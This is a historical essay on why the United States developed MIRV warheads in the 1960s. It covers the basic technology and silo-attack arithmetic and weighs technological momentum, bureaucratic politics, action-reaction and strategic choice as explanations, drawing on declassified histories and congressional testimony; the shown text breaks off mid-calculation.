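# Why the United States built MIRVs: technological momentum, bureaucratic politics and the comparison with AI companies

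## What MIRVs are and the rival explanations for them

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, is a missile payload that holds several nuclear warheads and sends each one to its own target. The United States was the first to build MIRVs, deploying them on the land-based Minuteman III missile in 1970 and the submarine-launched Poseidon in 1971. The Soviet Union followed in 1975 and 1978. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, Krepon, Wheeler and Mason (2016) judge that MIRVs did more to enlarge arsenals than any other technical advance of the Cold War.

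It is hard to say why the United States built MIRVs, because the official reason changed during the programme. In the early 1960s, Pentagon planners wanted to hit more targets with each missile. By the later 1960s, officials mostly defended MIRV as a way to get past Soviet missile defences, but deployment continued even after a 1972 treaty ruled out large defences on either side. If laboratories and contractors pushed the weapon through despite every objection, anyone who wants restraint has to act early. But if political leaders simply wanted the weapon, there was little restraint for momentum to overcome. The same question of what drives development now arises about the companies that build artificial intelligence.

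### How one missile reaches several targets

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) sits in a silo, an underground concrete tube with a heavy lid that protects it from all but a close explosion. A submarine-launched ballistic missile depends on concealment for protection. By the mid-1960s the United States had publicly settled on 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles on 41 submarines.

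Both are ballistic, meaning that the rocket motors burn for only a few minutes and the payload then coasts through space for most of a flight that can last half an hour. The payload's position and velocity when the motors stop therefore determine where it will land. On the earliest missiles, the payload was a single re-entry vehicle (RV), the heat-resistant shell that carries one warhead back through the atmosphere.

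A MIRVed missile adds one more stage, the bus, a small steerable stage that carries the RVs and has its own thrusters and fuel. On a Minuteman III, the three main stages burn for about a minute each and fall away, leaving the bus. The guidance computer turns the bus and adjusts its velocity until its path would end at the first target. The bus then releases one RV and backs gently away, and the RV coasts to its target with no further steering. The thrusters fire again to put the bus on a path to the second target, it releases the second RV, and the process repeats until the bus is empty. Small pushes are enough because the RVs coast for so long. A change of ten metres per second early in the coast moves the point of impact by ten kilometres or more. The bus was developed from upper stages that engineers had already built to release several satellites into different orbits.

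The bus's fuel supply limits how far apart the targets can be, and the bus, its fuel and the extra shells take up weight that could have gone into explosive power. Earlier Minuteman warheads had a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, equal to 1.2 million tons of TNT. Each Minuteman III warhead had a yield of about 170 kilotons, so three together had less than half the power of the single warhead they replaced.

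A simpler system than MIRV, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), releases its warheads in a cluster that falls around one target. American Polaris submarines carried MRV missiles in the 1960s. The difference matters if the defender has anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to destroy incoming warheads. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress that one large nuclear interceptor might destroy several warheads in a cluster, so the attacker needs to spread them further apart. He was speaking in hearings that led to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969). A MIRV's bus can spread the warheads to get them past defenses, but it also lets the attacker cover more targets, whether or not they are defended.

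### The arithmetic of attacking silos

Suppose an attacker fires 100 single-warhead missiles at enemy silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. One warhead per silo would leave about a fifth of the targeted silos standing, so the attacker assigns two. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so each pair has a 0.96 chance of destroying its silo. The 100 warheads can target 50 silos and destroy 50 × 0.96 = 48 of them on average.

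Now give each missile three warheads. The same 100 missiles carry 300 warheads, which cover 150 silos and destroy 144.

In the first case the attacker uses 100 missiles to destroy 48. It runs down its own force faster than the enemy's, which the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long, in a chapter of the book by Krepon and colleagues, call "dynamic disarmament". In the second case the attacker destroys more missiles than it uses. With these numbers each warhead destroys 0.48 silos on average, so the attacker needs a little over two warheads per missile to do this.

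The example leaves a lot out:

- Every missile launches, and every bus works. In practice planners would aim warheads from two different missiles at each silo, so that one failed launch does not spare it.
- The two warheads succeed or fail independently. In reality the first explosion can wreck the second warhead on its way in, an effect called fratricide that planners were slow to appreciate.
- The silos still have missiles in them when the warheads arrive.
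- Each of the three small warheads is as likely to destroy a silo as the one large warhead was.

Independence was a normal assumption at the time. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the programme, quotes published calculations that give one 50-kiloton warhead a 62% chance of destroying a typical silo and three such warheads a 95% chance, as independence implies (1 − 0.38³ ≈ 0.95). The argument depends mainly on the assumption about small warheads, which holds only if accuracy improves.

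### Why accuracy counts for more than yield

The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the warheads aimed at a point will land. A rule of thumb combines it with yield. The lethality $K$ of a warhead against a hard target, meaning one built to withstand blast, varies as

$$K = \frac{Y^{2/3}}{\mathrm{CEP}^2}$$

where $Y$ is the yield. The reasoning is geometrical. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows only as the cube root of its yield, so the area it can destroy grows as $Y^{2/3}$. The area over which warheads scatter grows as the square of the CEP. Lethality is the ratio of the two. Doubling the yield multiplies it by about 1.6, while halving the CEP multiplies it by 4.

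This mattered politically in 1969 and 1970, when supporters of an American missile defence said the Soviet Union was testing multiple warheads on its large SS-9 missile, at five megatons each, as weapons for destroying silos. They said American MIRVs were too small for that. Herbert York, a physicist who had once run the Pentagon's research office, disagreed in *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (1970). He accepted that the Soviet warhead had 25 times the yield of a Minuteman warhead and 100 times that of a Poseidon warhead. But he told the senators that threefold better accuracy makes up for the first gap and 4.6-fold better accuracy for the second. Both figures fit the rule, since 25 to the power 2/3 is about 8.5, close to 3² = 9, and 100 to the power 2/3 is about 21.5, close to 4.6² ≈ 21.2.

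York also gave kill chances. A 200-kiloton warhead (the figure then in public use for Minuteman III) with a CEP of an eighth of a nautical mile had a 95% chance of destroying a silo that could withstand 300 pounds per square inch. If $R$ is the distance within which the warhead destroys the silo, and misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-curve way, the chance of success is

$$P = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(R/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

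When $R$ equals the CEP this comes to one half, as the definition of CEP requires. Working from York's 95%, the same warhead has about an 80% chance at a sixth of a mile, the figure in the silo example, and only about 53% at a quarter of a mile, which was the accuracy that people commonly credited to American missiles in 1969. (York gave 95% for a 50-kiloton Poseidon warhead at a sixteenth of a mile as well. The rule makes that nearer 99%, so these numbers are rough.)

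On the public figures, then, the first American MIRVs were mediocre weapons against missile silos, but one improvement in guidance would make them good ones. York thought a cautious Soviet planner would expect that improvement. The German V-2 of 1944 missed by about four miles at a range of 200 miles. By 1970 people were discussing a miss of a quarter of a mile at 5,000 miles, a 400-fold improvement relative to range in 25 years.

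The appeal of many small warheads came from the number of places they could hit as well as from their accuracy. In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, compared ten 50-kiloton warheads with a single ten-megaton warhead, which had twenty times their combined yield. The ten smaller warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected targets, and between 1.2 and 1.7 times as many hardened silos.

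### Why vulnerable MIRVed missiles reward striking first

Suppose two countries have 150 silo missiles each, and one fires 100 at the other under the same assumptions as before. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker destroys 48 missiles and has 50 left against 102, so it would have done better to wait. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker destroys 144 and has 50 left against 6.

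This could happen without either country becoming more aggressive. Putting three warheads on a missile instead of one makes its silo a better target and makes the missile a better weapon for attacking such silos. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to fire first and a reason to suspect that the other has made the same calculation. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs concluded that MIRV by its nature "may increase the temptation for a preemptive first strike". York worried about the obvious remedy of launching one's own missiles as soon as radars report an attack. That would leave between a few minutes and twenty minutes to decide, too little time to find out whether the alarm is false.

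The six surviving missiles in the example could still destroy eighteen cities, and a real attacker would also face bombers and submarines at sea. It is hard to imagine a leader calling that a victory. Green and Long similarly say that the absolute number of surviving weapons determines the size of the retaliation. The incentive to strike first mainly influenced planners, who had to assume the worst about the other side's missiles and buy weapons accordingly.

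Foster defended MIRV as stabilising. The ability to survive a strike and penetrate the other side's defences increases stability, Foster told the committee, while the ability to destroy or intercept the opponent's weapons reduces it. By that test, MIRV can have either effect, because it helps a retaliatory force get through defences when modestly accurate but threatens silos when highly accurate.

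### Five explanations

Some of the rival explanations address slightly different questions. One might correctly explain why engineers thought of MIRV and another why nobody cancelled it, so the dates of decisions matter as much as the motives behind them.

The bluntest explanation is the technological imperative, the claim that once engineers can build a weapon, they will build it and their government will deploy it. It is related to technological determinism, which the historian of technology Thomas Hughes describes in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991) as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. The imperative, however, concerns whether a society can decline to build the technology in the first place. There is a trace of this idea in York's remark that independent aiming gave weapons engineers a better way of displaying their "technological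 virtuosity", and York later argued that nobody could have stopped MIRV.

If the imperative holds, a historian should find that deployment followed feasibility with little delay, that officials supplied the reasons afterwards, and that governments hardly ever turned down a weapon that would work. But in the same years, according to *The Origin of MIRV*, the United States cancelled all its development of long-range strategic cruise missiles and retired the ones it had, so the strict version is false regardless of why MIRV was built. A looser version has to say what set MIRV apart from the cancelled weapons, which requires some other explanation. The direction of technical progress also depended on who chose the problems. Hughes cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's research on missile guidance, which found that Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued the greatest possible accuracy because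 accuracy suited its skills and interests, while other laboratories and manufacturers put reliability and cost first.

Hughes proposed technological momentum in a 1994 essay, "Technological Momentum", which appears in Johnson's *Technology and Society*. He offered it as an alternative both to determinism and to the opposite view that social groups decide which designs survive. The theory concerns whole systems, which include the hardware and the companies, engineers, managers and sometimes regulators involved with it. Society can easily shape a system while it is young. As the system grows, it acquires people whose skills fit nothing else, special-purpose facilities and equipment, a bureaucracy and political supporters, and it starts to shape society more than society shapes it.

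The most relevant of Hughes's examples is the German chemical company BASF. During the First World War it built very expensive high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds for explosives and fertiliser. After the war it had far more capacity than customers, so its managers and engineers looked for other uses for the plants and their expertise. They used the same high-pressure chemistry to make methanol in the early 1920s and then gasoline from coal, which became the company's largest research investment of the Weimar years and led it into contracts with the Nazi government. People can also create momentum on purpose. Between 1945 and 1947, when others expected disarmament, General Leslie Groves enlarged the American system for making atomic weapons and brought in new laboratories and a major contractor, which helped the system outlast the war.

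Momentum can make continuing the sensible choice at each step, because of what earlier steps left in place, and still lead somewhere nobody would have chosen at the start. BASF's plant, for example, made the next product cheaper. Momentum therefore involves more than the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue because of money they have already spent and cannot recover. Hughes also thought momentum could be resisted. American car makers turned to smaller and cleaner cars after 1970 because fuel prices, foreign competitors and new laws put pressure on several parts of the system at once.

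The momentum theory implies that the early decisions on MIRV could have gone otherwise, that opposition became less effective as contracts and flight tests accumulated, and that the programme continued after its stated purpose had gone. The theory explains MIRV's origins less well, because in 1962 there was no MIRV industry to protect. There was already a very large missile industry, though, and a defender of the theory could reasonably argue that the momentum came from there.

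In the bureaucratic politics explanation, a government decision is the outcome of bargaining among organisations with different interests. The Air Force, the Navy and the office of the Secretary of Defense each had budgets, missions and independence to protect. Green and Long, who think such accounts overrated, summarise one version in which armed services prefer offensive doctrines because these reduce uncertainty, increase their freedom from civilian control and justify more equipment. If bargaining produced MIRV, the documents should show offices giving different, even incompatible, reasons for it, and reluctant offices being offered benefits in exchange for their support. A service should also resist MIRV wherever it threatens something the service wants more. If every office supported MIRV for the same reason, that would count against this explanation.

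According to the action-reaction account, each superpower built in response to what the other had built or seemed likely to build. York described one cycle to the Senate, in which a Soviet ABM led to the American MIRV, which led to a Soviet MIRV, which led to an American ABM. If the account is right, American decisions should come after intelligence about Soviet defences, their scale should bear some relation to the scale of the threat, and the programme should shrink when the threat does. Weapons take years to develop, however, so a prudent government reacts to forecasts. This anticipatory version of the theory is harder to test, because almost any purchase can look like a reaction to some forecast. Evidence that particular forecasts changed particular decisions would support it. But York also testified that the early work on MIRV came largely out of a contest between American designers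 of missiles and American designers of defences, which needed no Soviet provocation.

The last explanation is that leaders made a deliberate strategic choice to build MIRV after weighing it against the alternatives. They might have wanted it for counterforce (targeting the other side's military forces, above all its missiles), to penetrate defences, or to cover more targets without buying more missiles. Green and Long argue for a version of this explanation, in which successive administrations sought the ability to destroy hard targets because they feared how allies and adversaries would read the nuclear balance. Their evidence comes mostly from the 1970s, after the first MIRVs were in service, so it bears more on why the United States kept and improved the weapon than on why it first built it.

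If strategic choice explains MIRVs, senior officials should have compared options before committing themselves, and the design should have followed from their aim. The design is useful evidence because officials can tailor a speech to an audience more easily than they can a missile. A missile meant only to get through a defence and retaliate against cities needs many warheads but not great accuracy. The House committee noticed this in 1969, when it found that Pentagon officials were seeking better accuracy for Poseidon against "hard targets".

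### The decision in outline, 1962 to 1970

- 1962: The Air Force has a new re-entry vehicle, the Mark 12, in development, though not yet for independent targeting. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, which presents a declassified history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, treats this as the key year, because small thermonuclear warheads and manoeuvring space stages had both become available.
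- March 1964: The Pentagon authorises development of the Mark 12 for both Minuteman and Polaris.
- Autumn 1964: In the budget review for fiscal year 1966, officials decide to develop a MIRV system for Minuteman and a larger submarine missile that will also carry MIRVs. In November they direct the Navy's missile office to include both MIRV and better guidance in its design.
- January 1965: President Lyndon Johnson announces the submarine missile under the name Poseidon.
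- 1966: Officials decide to enlarge Minuteman's third stage. The result, Minuteman III, can lift a bus and three warheads.
- 1968: Flight tests of MIRVed missiles begin.
- 1969: Resolutions for a joint American and Soviet freeze on testing and deployment gather 113 sponsors in the House of Representatives. In October the House subcommittee that held the hearings urges the executive branch to seek a freeze in the coming arms talks.
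- 1970: The Air Force deploys the first Minuteman III missiles.

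## 1955 to 1963: the inventions behind MIRV

The parts of a MIRV came from programmes that mostly had other purposes. The Navy wanted its missiles to get through defences, the military space programme wanted to launch several satellites on one rocket, and the Air Force wanted to land a single warhead closer to its target. Engineers didn't start to discuss combining the parts until around 1962.

Ruchonnet (1976), in *MIRV*, gives the fullest chronology. This is the Livermore laboratory's classified history, which the Defense Department released in 1997 with many deletions. Livermore designed the warhead for Minuteman III, so Ruchonnet was writing for an interested party. In the opening summary, Ruchonnet traces the need for MIRV back to the mid-1950s and calls the weapon "fully justifiable", but the events in the detailed chronology are less tidy. People proposed multiple warheads in the mid-1950s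 but independent aiming only in 1962, and much of what they asked for in between was something else. (The National Security Archive's page about the document mistakenly dates multiple warheads to the mid-1960s.) Ruchonnet also took the account of the satellite-launching stages from an article by Herbert York, so the two count as one source on that subject.

### Getting past a defence that did not exist yet

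In 1955, about a year after the United States began developing its first ICBM, the Army asked Bell Telephone Laboratories whether anyone could shoot such a missile down. People then thought of the problem as hitting a bullet with a bullet, and they expected simple warheads to arrive one at a time, as York told the Senate in 1970. Bell's engineers judged that radar, computers, rockets and nuclear explosives were good enough for that, and work on the Nike Zeus interceptor began late in 1956. The work accelerated after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, when Nike Zeus was a top Pentagon priority, according to a technical history by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA).

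Missile designers had started to think about decoys in 1955 too. In 1957 engineers at Convair, which was building the Atlas ICBM, considered loading it with several decoys or warheads. Around the time of Sputnik the office of the Secretary of Defense set up a committee, usually called the Bradley Committee, to find out whether designers of offensive missiles should take missile defence seriously. Early in 1958 the committee answered that they should and listed the available countermeasures, including decoys, chaff (clouds of metal strips that reflect radar), fragments of the rocket's fuel tank, warheads with a small radar reflection, a nuclear explosion to blind the radars, and multiple warheads. Most of the others work by confusing the defence, but extra warheads work even if the defence can identify every object, because it has to fire an interceptor at each warhead.

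So a government office asked for this work, although engineers had thought of it slightly earlier on their own. But very little hardware followed. Serious development of decoys began only in 1959. When the first Minuteman missiles entered service in October 1962, their re-entry vehicles had none of the features that designers knew would help them get past a defence, because the Air Force had wanted the missile quickly. Ruchonnet notes that designers had thought of all the main schemes before 1960, yet by 1961 the government had paid for only one.

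The Polaris A-3, the third model of the Navy's submarine missile, carried a cluster of warheads. In August 1959 a Navy committee reported that Soviet defences might do serious damage to incoming warheads by 1963 to 1965. The committee saw no practical way to shape a re-entry vehicle so that radar would detect it too late. It recommended overwhelming the defence with decoys, multiple warheads and several missiles fired together. The Navy chose an MRV with three warheads, which needs no bus. It paid for multiple warheads several years before MIRV, and wasn't trying to hit more than one target per missile.

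### The American defence that American missiles had to beat

York told the senators that American designers of missile defence had issued a technical challenge to the designers of missiles, who accepted it and issued one in return. The missile designers did not take defence very seriously at first, but by 1960 progress on Nike Zeus and growing evidence of a large Soviet effort had forced them to. Multiple warheads emerged from this contest as the most promising countermeasure, and methods of aiming each warhead separately came "shortly after".

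The classified papers that Ruchonnet excerpts support this account. They also show something York did not mention in the testimony, which is that American intelligence knew very little about the Soviet defence, so analysts modelled it on the American one. In 1961 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee acknowledged that the current model of the Soviet threat was based on Nike Zeus. In August of that year analysts in the Pentagon's research office used the same comparison. They warned that if the Soviet Union had improved its anti-aircraft missiles enough, the whole planned Minuteman force and the first two models of Polaris could be almost useless by mid-1964. They urged the Air Force to make Minuteman dispose of its empty third stage, a large object that would otherwise travel beside the warhead and give it away. Even then, they thought, a Soviet system as good as Nike Zeus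 could defeat the re-entry vehicle.

Meanwhile, the missile designers' ideas became arguments against Nike Zeus. Jack Ruina, who oversaw air defence research at the Pentagon, told Congress in May 1960 that an enemy could saturate the system by making decoys or real warheads arrive almost together. Ruina had sat on the Bradley Committee. The same small group of experts was thus comparing attack with defence, and its conclusions about one directly influenced decisions about the other.

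The contest extended to the warheads. During the 1960s American laboratories built nuclear devices that gave off different mixtures of X-rays, neutrons and gamma rays. Planners assumed that Soviet interceptors might carry similar devices, a habit that Ruchonnet calls "mirror-technology" estimation, so they treated each new American device as a possible threat to American re-entry vehicles. Contractors redesigned the Mark 12, the vehicle that eventually flew on Minuteman III, several times to survive these threats, so in this case the contest delayed MIRV.

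Soviet engineers carried out high-altitude nuclear tests connected with missile defence in October 1961 and October 1962, and the Soviet defence minister announced in 1961 that they had solved the problem of destroying rockets in flight. The Pentagon had good reason to worry, but American designers could not get a specification from this Soviet activity, so they used Nike Zeus as their model of a missile defence.

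York told the senators that the move from a cluster to independent aiming had military reasons, because it was more flexible and made the defender's job harder, but that it also gave engineers a chance to show off their technical skill. That last motive is hard to check. York was well placed to know, having been Livermore's first director before going to the Pentagon, but by 1970 he was also asking the Senate to help stop the weapon. Ruchonnet concedes that most evidence about policymakers' views and prejudices was never written down.

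York also said that early work on MIRV and ABM did not come mainly from careful operations analysis. The Pentagon and its contractors produced detailed comparisons of single and multiple warheads in 1961, 1962 and 1963, so he was wrong if he meant that nobody did any. But these studies tested American payloads against an imagined defence, mostly an American one, which is close to what York was complaining about.

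### What would fit on a Minuteman

Minuteman burned solid fuel, so crews could keep it ready for years and launch it almost at once. It was also small, since a solid-fuel motor of its size was at the limit of what engineers could make in 1956. The Air Force fixed the missile's dimensions in the requirements it issued in August 1958, and nobody later authorised the money for a larger missile and silo.

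A design study of August 1962 allowed 1,100 pounds (500 kilograms) for the payload. Divided equally among three warheads, that is less than 370 pounds each, even without decoys or the machinery that releases the warheads. The science advisers' panel had explained in 1961 that decoys, extra warheads, radar jammers and shielding would probably all work as separate designs, but that they competed for the same weight.

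This made Minuteman's payload awkward to divide. In 1961 the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division studied putting several new re-entry vehicles on a single missile, considering Minuteman, the much larger Titan II, Atlas and Titan I. The following year, analysts at Avco, which made re-entry vehicles, did a study for the Air Force comparing one large warhead with several smaller ones, which could be released in a line or from a spinning platform. They found that the advantage of multiple warheads over a single one grew with the payload, and this was one of the results that depended least on the details of the defence. On that basis Titan II was a better candidate than Minuteman. But there were too few Titan IIs to justify a new system. The Air Force was about to retire Atlas and Titan I, and it was buying Minuteman in large numbers.

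The weight limit also affected the choice between warheads and decoys. A decoy has to look like a warhead to radar, and one that still does so deep in the atmosphere cannot be very light. In August 1963 W. B. Graham of the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research institute, compared the two for attacks on defended cities. He concluded, in a result Ruchonnet quotes, that more warheads were better than decoys unless the defence could intercept many hundreds, perhaps thousands, of objects. This held even for decoys weighing only 25 to 30% as much as a loaded re-entry vehicle, which Graham thought might surprise people.

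A simple example shows the same pattern. Suppose a missile can carry either three warheads, or two warheads and four decoys, each a quarter of a warhead's weight. Suppose also that the defence cannot tell decoys from warheads and that every interceptor destroys one object.

- With one interceptor per missile, the first load gets two warheads through. The second gets 1.67 through on average, since the interceptor has a one in three chance of picking a warhead.
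- With two interceptors per missile, the first load gets one warhead through and the second gets 1.33 through.

The loads are equally effective at 1.5 interceptors per missile, or 1,500 interceptors against 1,000 missiles. This calculation favors the decoys because it assumes they are perfect. The Air Force worked on decoys for more than a decade and never got one for Minuteman that met the specification. After decoys failed, designers who wanted more objects in the sky had to use real warheads, and on Minuteman those had to be small.

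### Small warheads and better guidance

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that owned the weapons laboratories, paid for research on small thermonuclear warheads. By 1962 this research was well advanced, but the Air Force's formal plan did not yet depend on it. The August 1962 study for the Mark 12 called for a light vehicle and a heavy one, with each missile carrying only one.

In December the Pentagon's research office interrupted the bidding and redirected the programme. That month the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company that advised the Air Force on its missiles, circulated a memorandum on how best to divide the payload. Livermore had supplied a curve showing the yield the laboratories expected from a warhead of a given weight between 1965 and 1970. Aerospace's engineers converted this into a curve for complete re-entry vehicles and looked for the best combination.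 According to Ruchonnet, the weight and yield they arrived at were essentially those of the Mark 12 that entered service in 1970.

This is the clearest case of a laboratory helping to shape what the military asked for. Livermore forecast what it could build, a contractor worked out the best use of it, and a revised Air Force study in January 1963 planned for two light vehicles on earlier Minuteman missiles and three on later ones. But the Pentagon's research office had stopped the previous plan and asked the Atomic Energy Commission to join a new study. Both happened in the same month, so it is hard to tell whether the laboratory prompted the Pentagon or the reverse. The laboratories also could not supply everything the Air Force wanted. In April 1963 a feasibility study found that the yield the Air Force wanted from the heavy vehicle was "not technically feasible".

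Better re-entry vehicles also saved weight. The first ones absorbed the heat of re-entry with a thick metal heat sink. Later ones had a coating that burned away and took the heat with it. David Stumpf, in a collection from the Air Force Historical Foundation (2025), credits the Army's Jupiter missile programme with pioneering this method, and writes that the lighter vehicles allowed larger payloads and improved accuracy. Avco and General Electric did much of the industrial work. AIAA's *GE ReEntry Systems Historic Aerospace Site* (2026) describes how General Electric moved about 250 people into a former freight warehouse in Philadelphia in 1956 and turned the railway level into a factory for re-entry vehicles. So by the time anyone proposed MIRV, companies already had the staff and machinery to make re-entry vehicles, and an obvious interest in selling more than one per missile. That interest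 did not always determine what they reported, since Avco's own analysts concluded that Minuteman had less to gain than larger missiles.

The United States improved its missile guidance to make single warheads more accurate. When it decided to build an ICBM in 1954, planners thought a missile could land within five miles of a target 5,000 miles away, and that this was accurate enough. Minuteman II then brought a fivefold improvement in accuracy, which Green and Long, in the Stimson Center volume on MIRVs, attribute to the Air Force's wish to hit hardened Soviet targets. Minuteman II carried one warhead, and its successor, which carried three, was only slightly more accurate.

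The first designers of multiple warheads also did not concentrate on hardened silos. In Avco's 1962 study, a blast pressure of 25 pounds per square inch or less was enough to destroy 69% of existing Soviet point targets, meaning small ones such as a single installation. None needed 100. (The silos in the calculations of 1970 could withstand 300.) Planners expected some targets to become harder. But in 1963 and 1964 they had accurate coordinates for only about a tenth of the 70 or so Soviet ICBM launch pads they knew of, so even a very accurate missile would have been of little use against the rest.

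### Stages that could drop off several satellites

The first of the satellite stages that led to the MIRV bus was Able-Star, which flew on the Thor rocket. It was the first space vehicle whose main engine could shut down and restart. Its early payloads came from military satellite programmes. It first flew in April 1960, and two months later it carried two satellites into orbit together: a Transit, part of the system that let missile submarines fix their positions, and a Naval Research Laboratory satellite for studying the sun's radiation.

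A compressed spring pushed the smaller satellite away at only 1.5 feet (about half a metre) per second. On a long-range missile, a push of that size would move the point of impact by roughly half a kilometre, far too little to reach another city. In 1963 Agena, another restartable stage, completed the harder task of placing two Vela satellites, designed to detect nuclear tests, on opposite sides of a very high orbit.

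Transtage, the upper stage of the Air Force's Titan III rocket, came closest to a MIRV bus. Its designers had no particular mission in mind. On 16 June 1966 it released eight communications satellites into eight slightly different orbits, about 21,000 miles up. Between releases it used small thrusters to add a little speed, much as a MIRV bus does between warheads. The sequence took three minutes.

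Ruchonnet calls Able-Star and Transtage direct predecessors of the bus. That is fair as a description of the engineering, but the 1966 flight came well over a year after the Pentagon had decided to develop MIRV. In 1962 designers had a restartable stage that had flown and plans for a better one, but no machine had yet done the whole job. The knowledge probably spread through people and firms that worked on both kinds of rocket. For example, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *The History Of Aerospace*, the company worked on Minuteman payloads while also helping to turn Atlas, Titan and Minuteman missiles into space launchers.

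### Having the parts and deciding to use them

Ruchonnet places the MIRV concept in late 1962 and early 1963 and reports that several people can claim to have invented it independently. We would expect this if the parts were widely known and many engineers were working on the same problem.

Government planners had also identified a need that MIRV could meet. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, told the Senate in 1968 that planners in 1961 and 1962 had counted more targets than Minuteman missiles. In the same answer, which *The Origin of MIRV* reproduces, he said that MIRV was originally meant to cover more targets and that its usefulness against missile defences came second. This seems to contradict York, whose account begins with missile defence, but less so if multiple warheads and independent aiming are separate inventions. The record from 1957 to 1961 is almost entirely about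 getting past defences, and a cluster of warheads can do that without independent aiming. A shortage of missiles relative to targets is a reason to aim the warheads separately. However, Foster was speaking six years later, and Ruchonnet gives both reasons equal weight.

The contractors and laboratories proposed far more than the government bought, so feasibility alone was not enough to put a design into service. In 1962 Avco designed a re-entry vehicle that could dodge interceptors with a 60 g turn in the last 50,000 feet of its fall, but the Air Force did not put it on Minuteman. The companion vehicles for Titan and Atlas never got past the study stage. One of Minuteman's engine contractors spent years trying to sell the Air Force a wider third stage, which would have solved much of the payload problem, and succeeded only in 1966.

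Early in the 1960s, Soviet engineers sent probes towards Venus from a satellite already in orbit, which according to *The Origin of MIRV* required at least a basic form of the Transtage technology. No Soviet MIRV entered service until 1975. This suggests that a country could have an important part of the technology for years without building the weapon. The evidence is weak, though, because releasing one probe is much easier than aiming several warheads, and a MIRV also needs small warheads and good guidance.

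The number of separate programmes made MIRV harder to block at this stage. Cancelling Transtage would have left Agena, and cancelling the Air Force's multiple-warhead studies would have left Polaris A-3. York went further in *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, concluding that the weapon was probably unstoppable. But none of these programmes committed the government to putting independently aimed warheads on a missile. In 1963 the Pentagon approved multiple warheads for Minuteman as a cluster for use against a single target, even though officials and contractors had been discussing MIRV for about a year.

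## 1962 to 1965: how the Air Force, the Navy and McNamara's office came to agree

At the end of 1963 the Air Force was still planning only a cluster of warheads for Minuteman, and the Navy had no plan for MIRV. By July 1965 the Air Force had hired a contractor to develop a bus, and President Johnson had announced a submarine missile that would also need a bus. This change required the agreement of the Air Force, the Navy and the civilian office of Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968.

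In *Making the MIRV* (1975), the political scientist Ted Greenwood found that the weapon served different purposes for different offices. If so, they could all support it without agreeing on what it was for. Much of the detail comes from Ruchonnet and from *Adapting to Flexible Response*, the Pentagon's official history of how it bought weapons in the 1960s. That history is an inside account, because it comes from the historical office of McNamara's own department, the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

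### McNamara's ceiling on missiles

In 1958 planners expected a Minuteman missile to cost $350,000, assuming the Air Force would buy 4,000. About five years later the estimate was $1.45 million each for 800. An Air Force analyst argued that the shorter production run explained much of the increase. But in November 1962 the Air Force had to admit that Minuteman would cost $419 million more than budgeted. By 1965, according to the OSD Historical Office, cost was the central consideration in every major decision about the missile. McNamara limited the force to 1,000 missiles.

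Planners had already counted more targets than that, and the list was growing. McNamara could buy more missiles or put more warheads on the ones he had. At the 1963 price, another 1,000 single-warhead missiles would have cost about $1.45 billion, although a longer production run would have lowered the price. Putting three warheads on each existing missile would have covered up to 2,000 more targets from the same silos. Ruchonnet reports that McNamara thought MIRV was the cheapest way to add warheads. It also gave him an answer to generals who said that 1,000 missiles were too few.

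MIRV also helped McNamara against the Army, which wanted to build a missile defence. In September 1964 the Army awarded a $309.6 million contract for its new system, Nike-X, the largest single contract in the Army's history until then. McNamara doubted that any such system would work well enough to justify the cost. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, the Air Force general Glenn Kent describes a Pentagon study that took him most of a year and supported this view. It mainly concluded that the Soviet Union could enlarge its attack enough to overwhelm any American system for limiting damage, and for less money than the system cost. An American MIRV would demonstrate the same point in practice. If it could defeat a Soviet defence cheaply, a Soviet equivalent could presumably defeat Nike-X.

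McNamara could have tried to make the same point with decoys, which were lighter than warheads and did not add to the arsenal. But Pentagon officials had come to think that decoys were dangerous to rely on, because the Soviet Union might secretly get better at recognising them. The Navy soon found how easily decoys could fail. Between July 1963 and July 1964 Lockheed, which built the Polaris missile, completed kits to help the Polaris A-3 get past a defence like Nike Zeus. Each kit had six decoys, some chaff and some radar jammers.

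In November 1964 the Soviet army paraded a different kind of interceptor, Galosh, through Red Square. It was meant to work above the atmosphere and had a very powerful warhead. The kits were no use against it, because the chaff and jammers covered the wrong frequencies and the decoys were too small for Galosh's low-frequency radars to detect. The spacing of the A-3's three real warheads was also wrong for an interceptor with such a large explosion, though a bus could at least change that.

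The most active official in McNamara's office was Harold Brown, the director of defense research and engineering. Brown had run the Livermore laboratory before coming to the Pentagon, as had his predecessor, York, and his successor, John Foster. All three were civilians, but as weapons scientists they already understood what a small thermonuclear warhead could do.

### The Air Force: large warheads and more missiles

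The Air Force was divided over MIRV. Its Ballistic Systems Division, which managed missile development, liked multiple warheads, and in March 1964 General Electric completed a study for the division on re-entry vehicles even lighter than the Mark 12. Strategic Air Command, which would have to fire the missiles, and some of the most senior people in the service resisted MIRV and wanted large warheads. Among these senior people, Ruchonnet names General Curtis LeMay, the chief of staff until early 1965; his successor, General John McConnell; and Brockway McMillan, a senior civilian.

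Their preference was partly a habit from the 1950s, when American strategy relied on massive retaliation. But it also made sense if the target was a silo. Minuteman III would replace one 1.2-megaton warhead with three of 170 kilotons, and planners did not intend to make it any more accurate. By the lethality rule, each small warhead therefore had

$$\left(\frac{0.17}{1.2}\right)^{2/3} \approx 0.27$$

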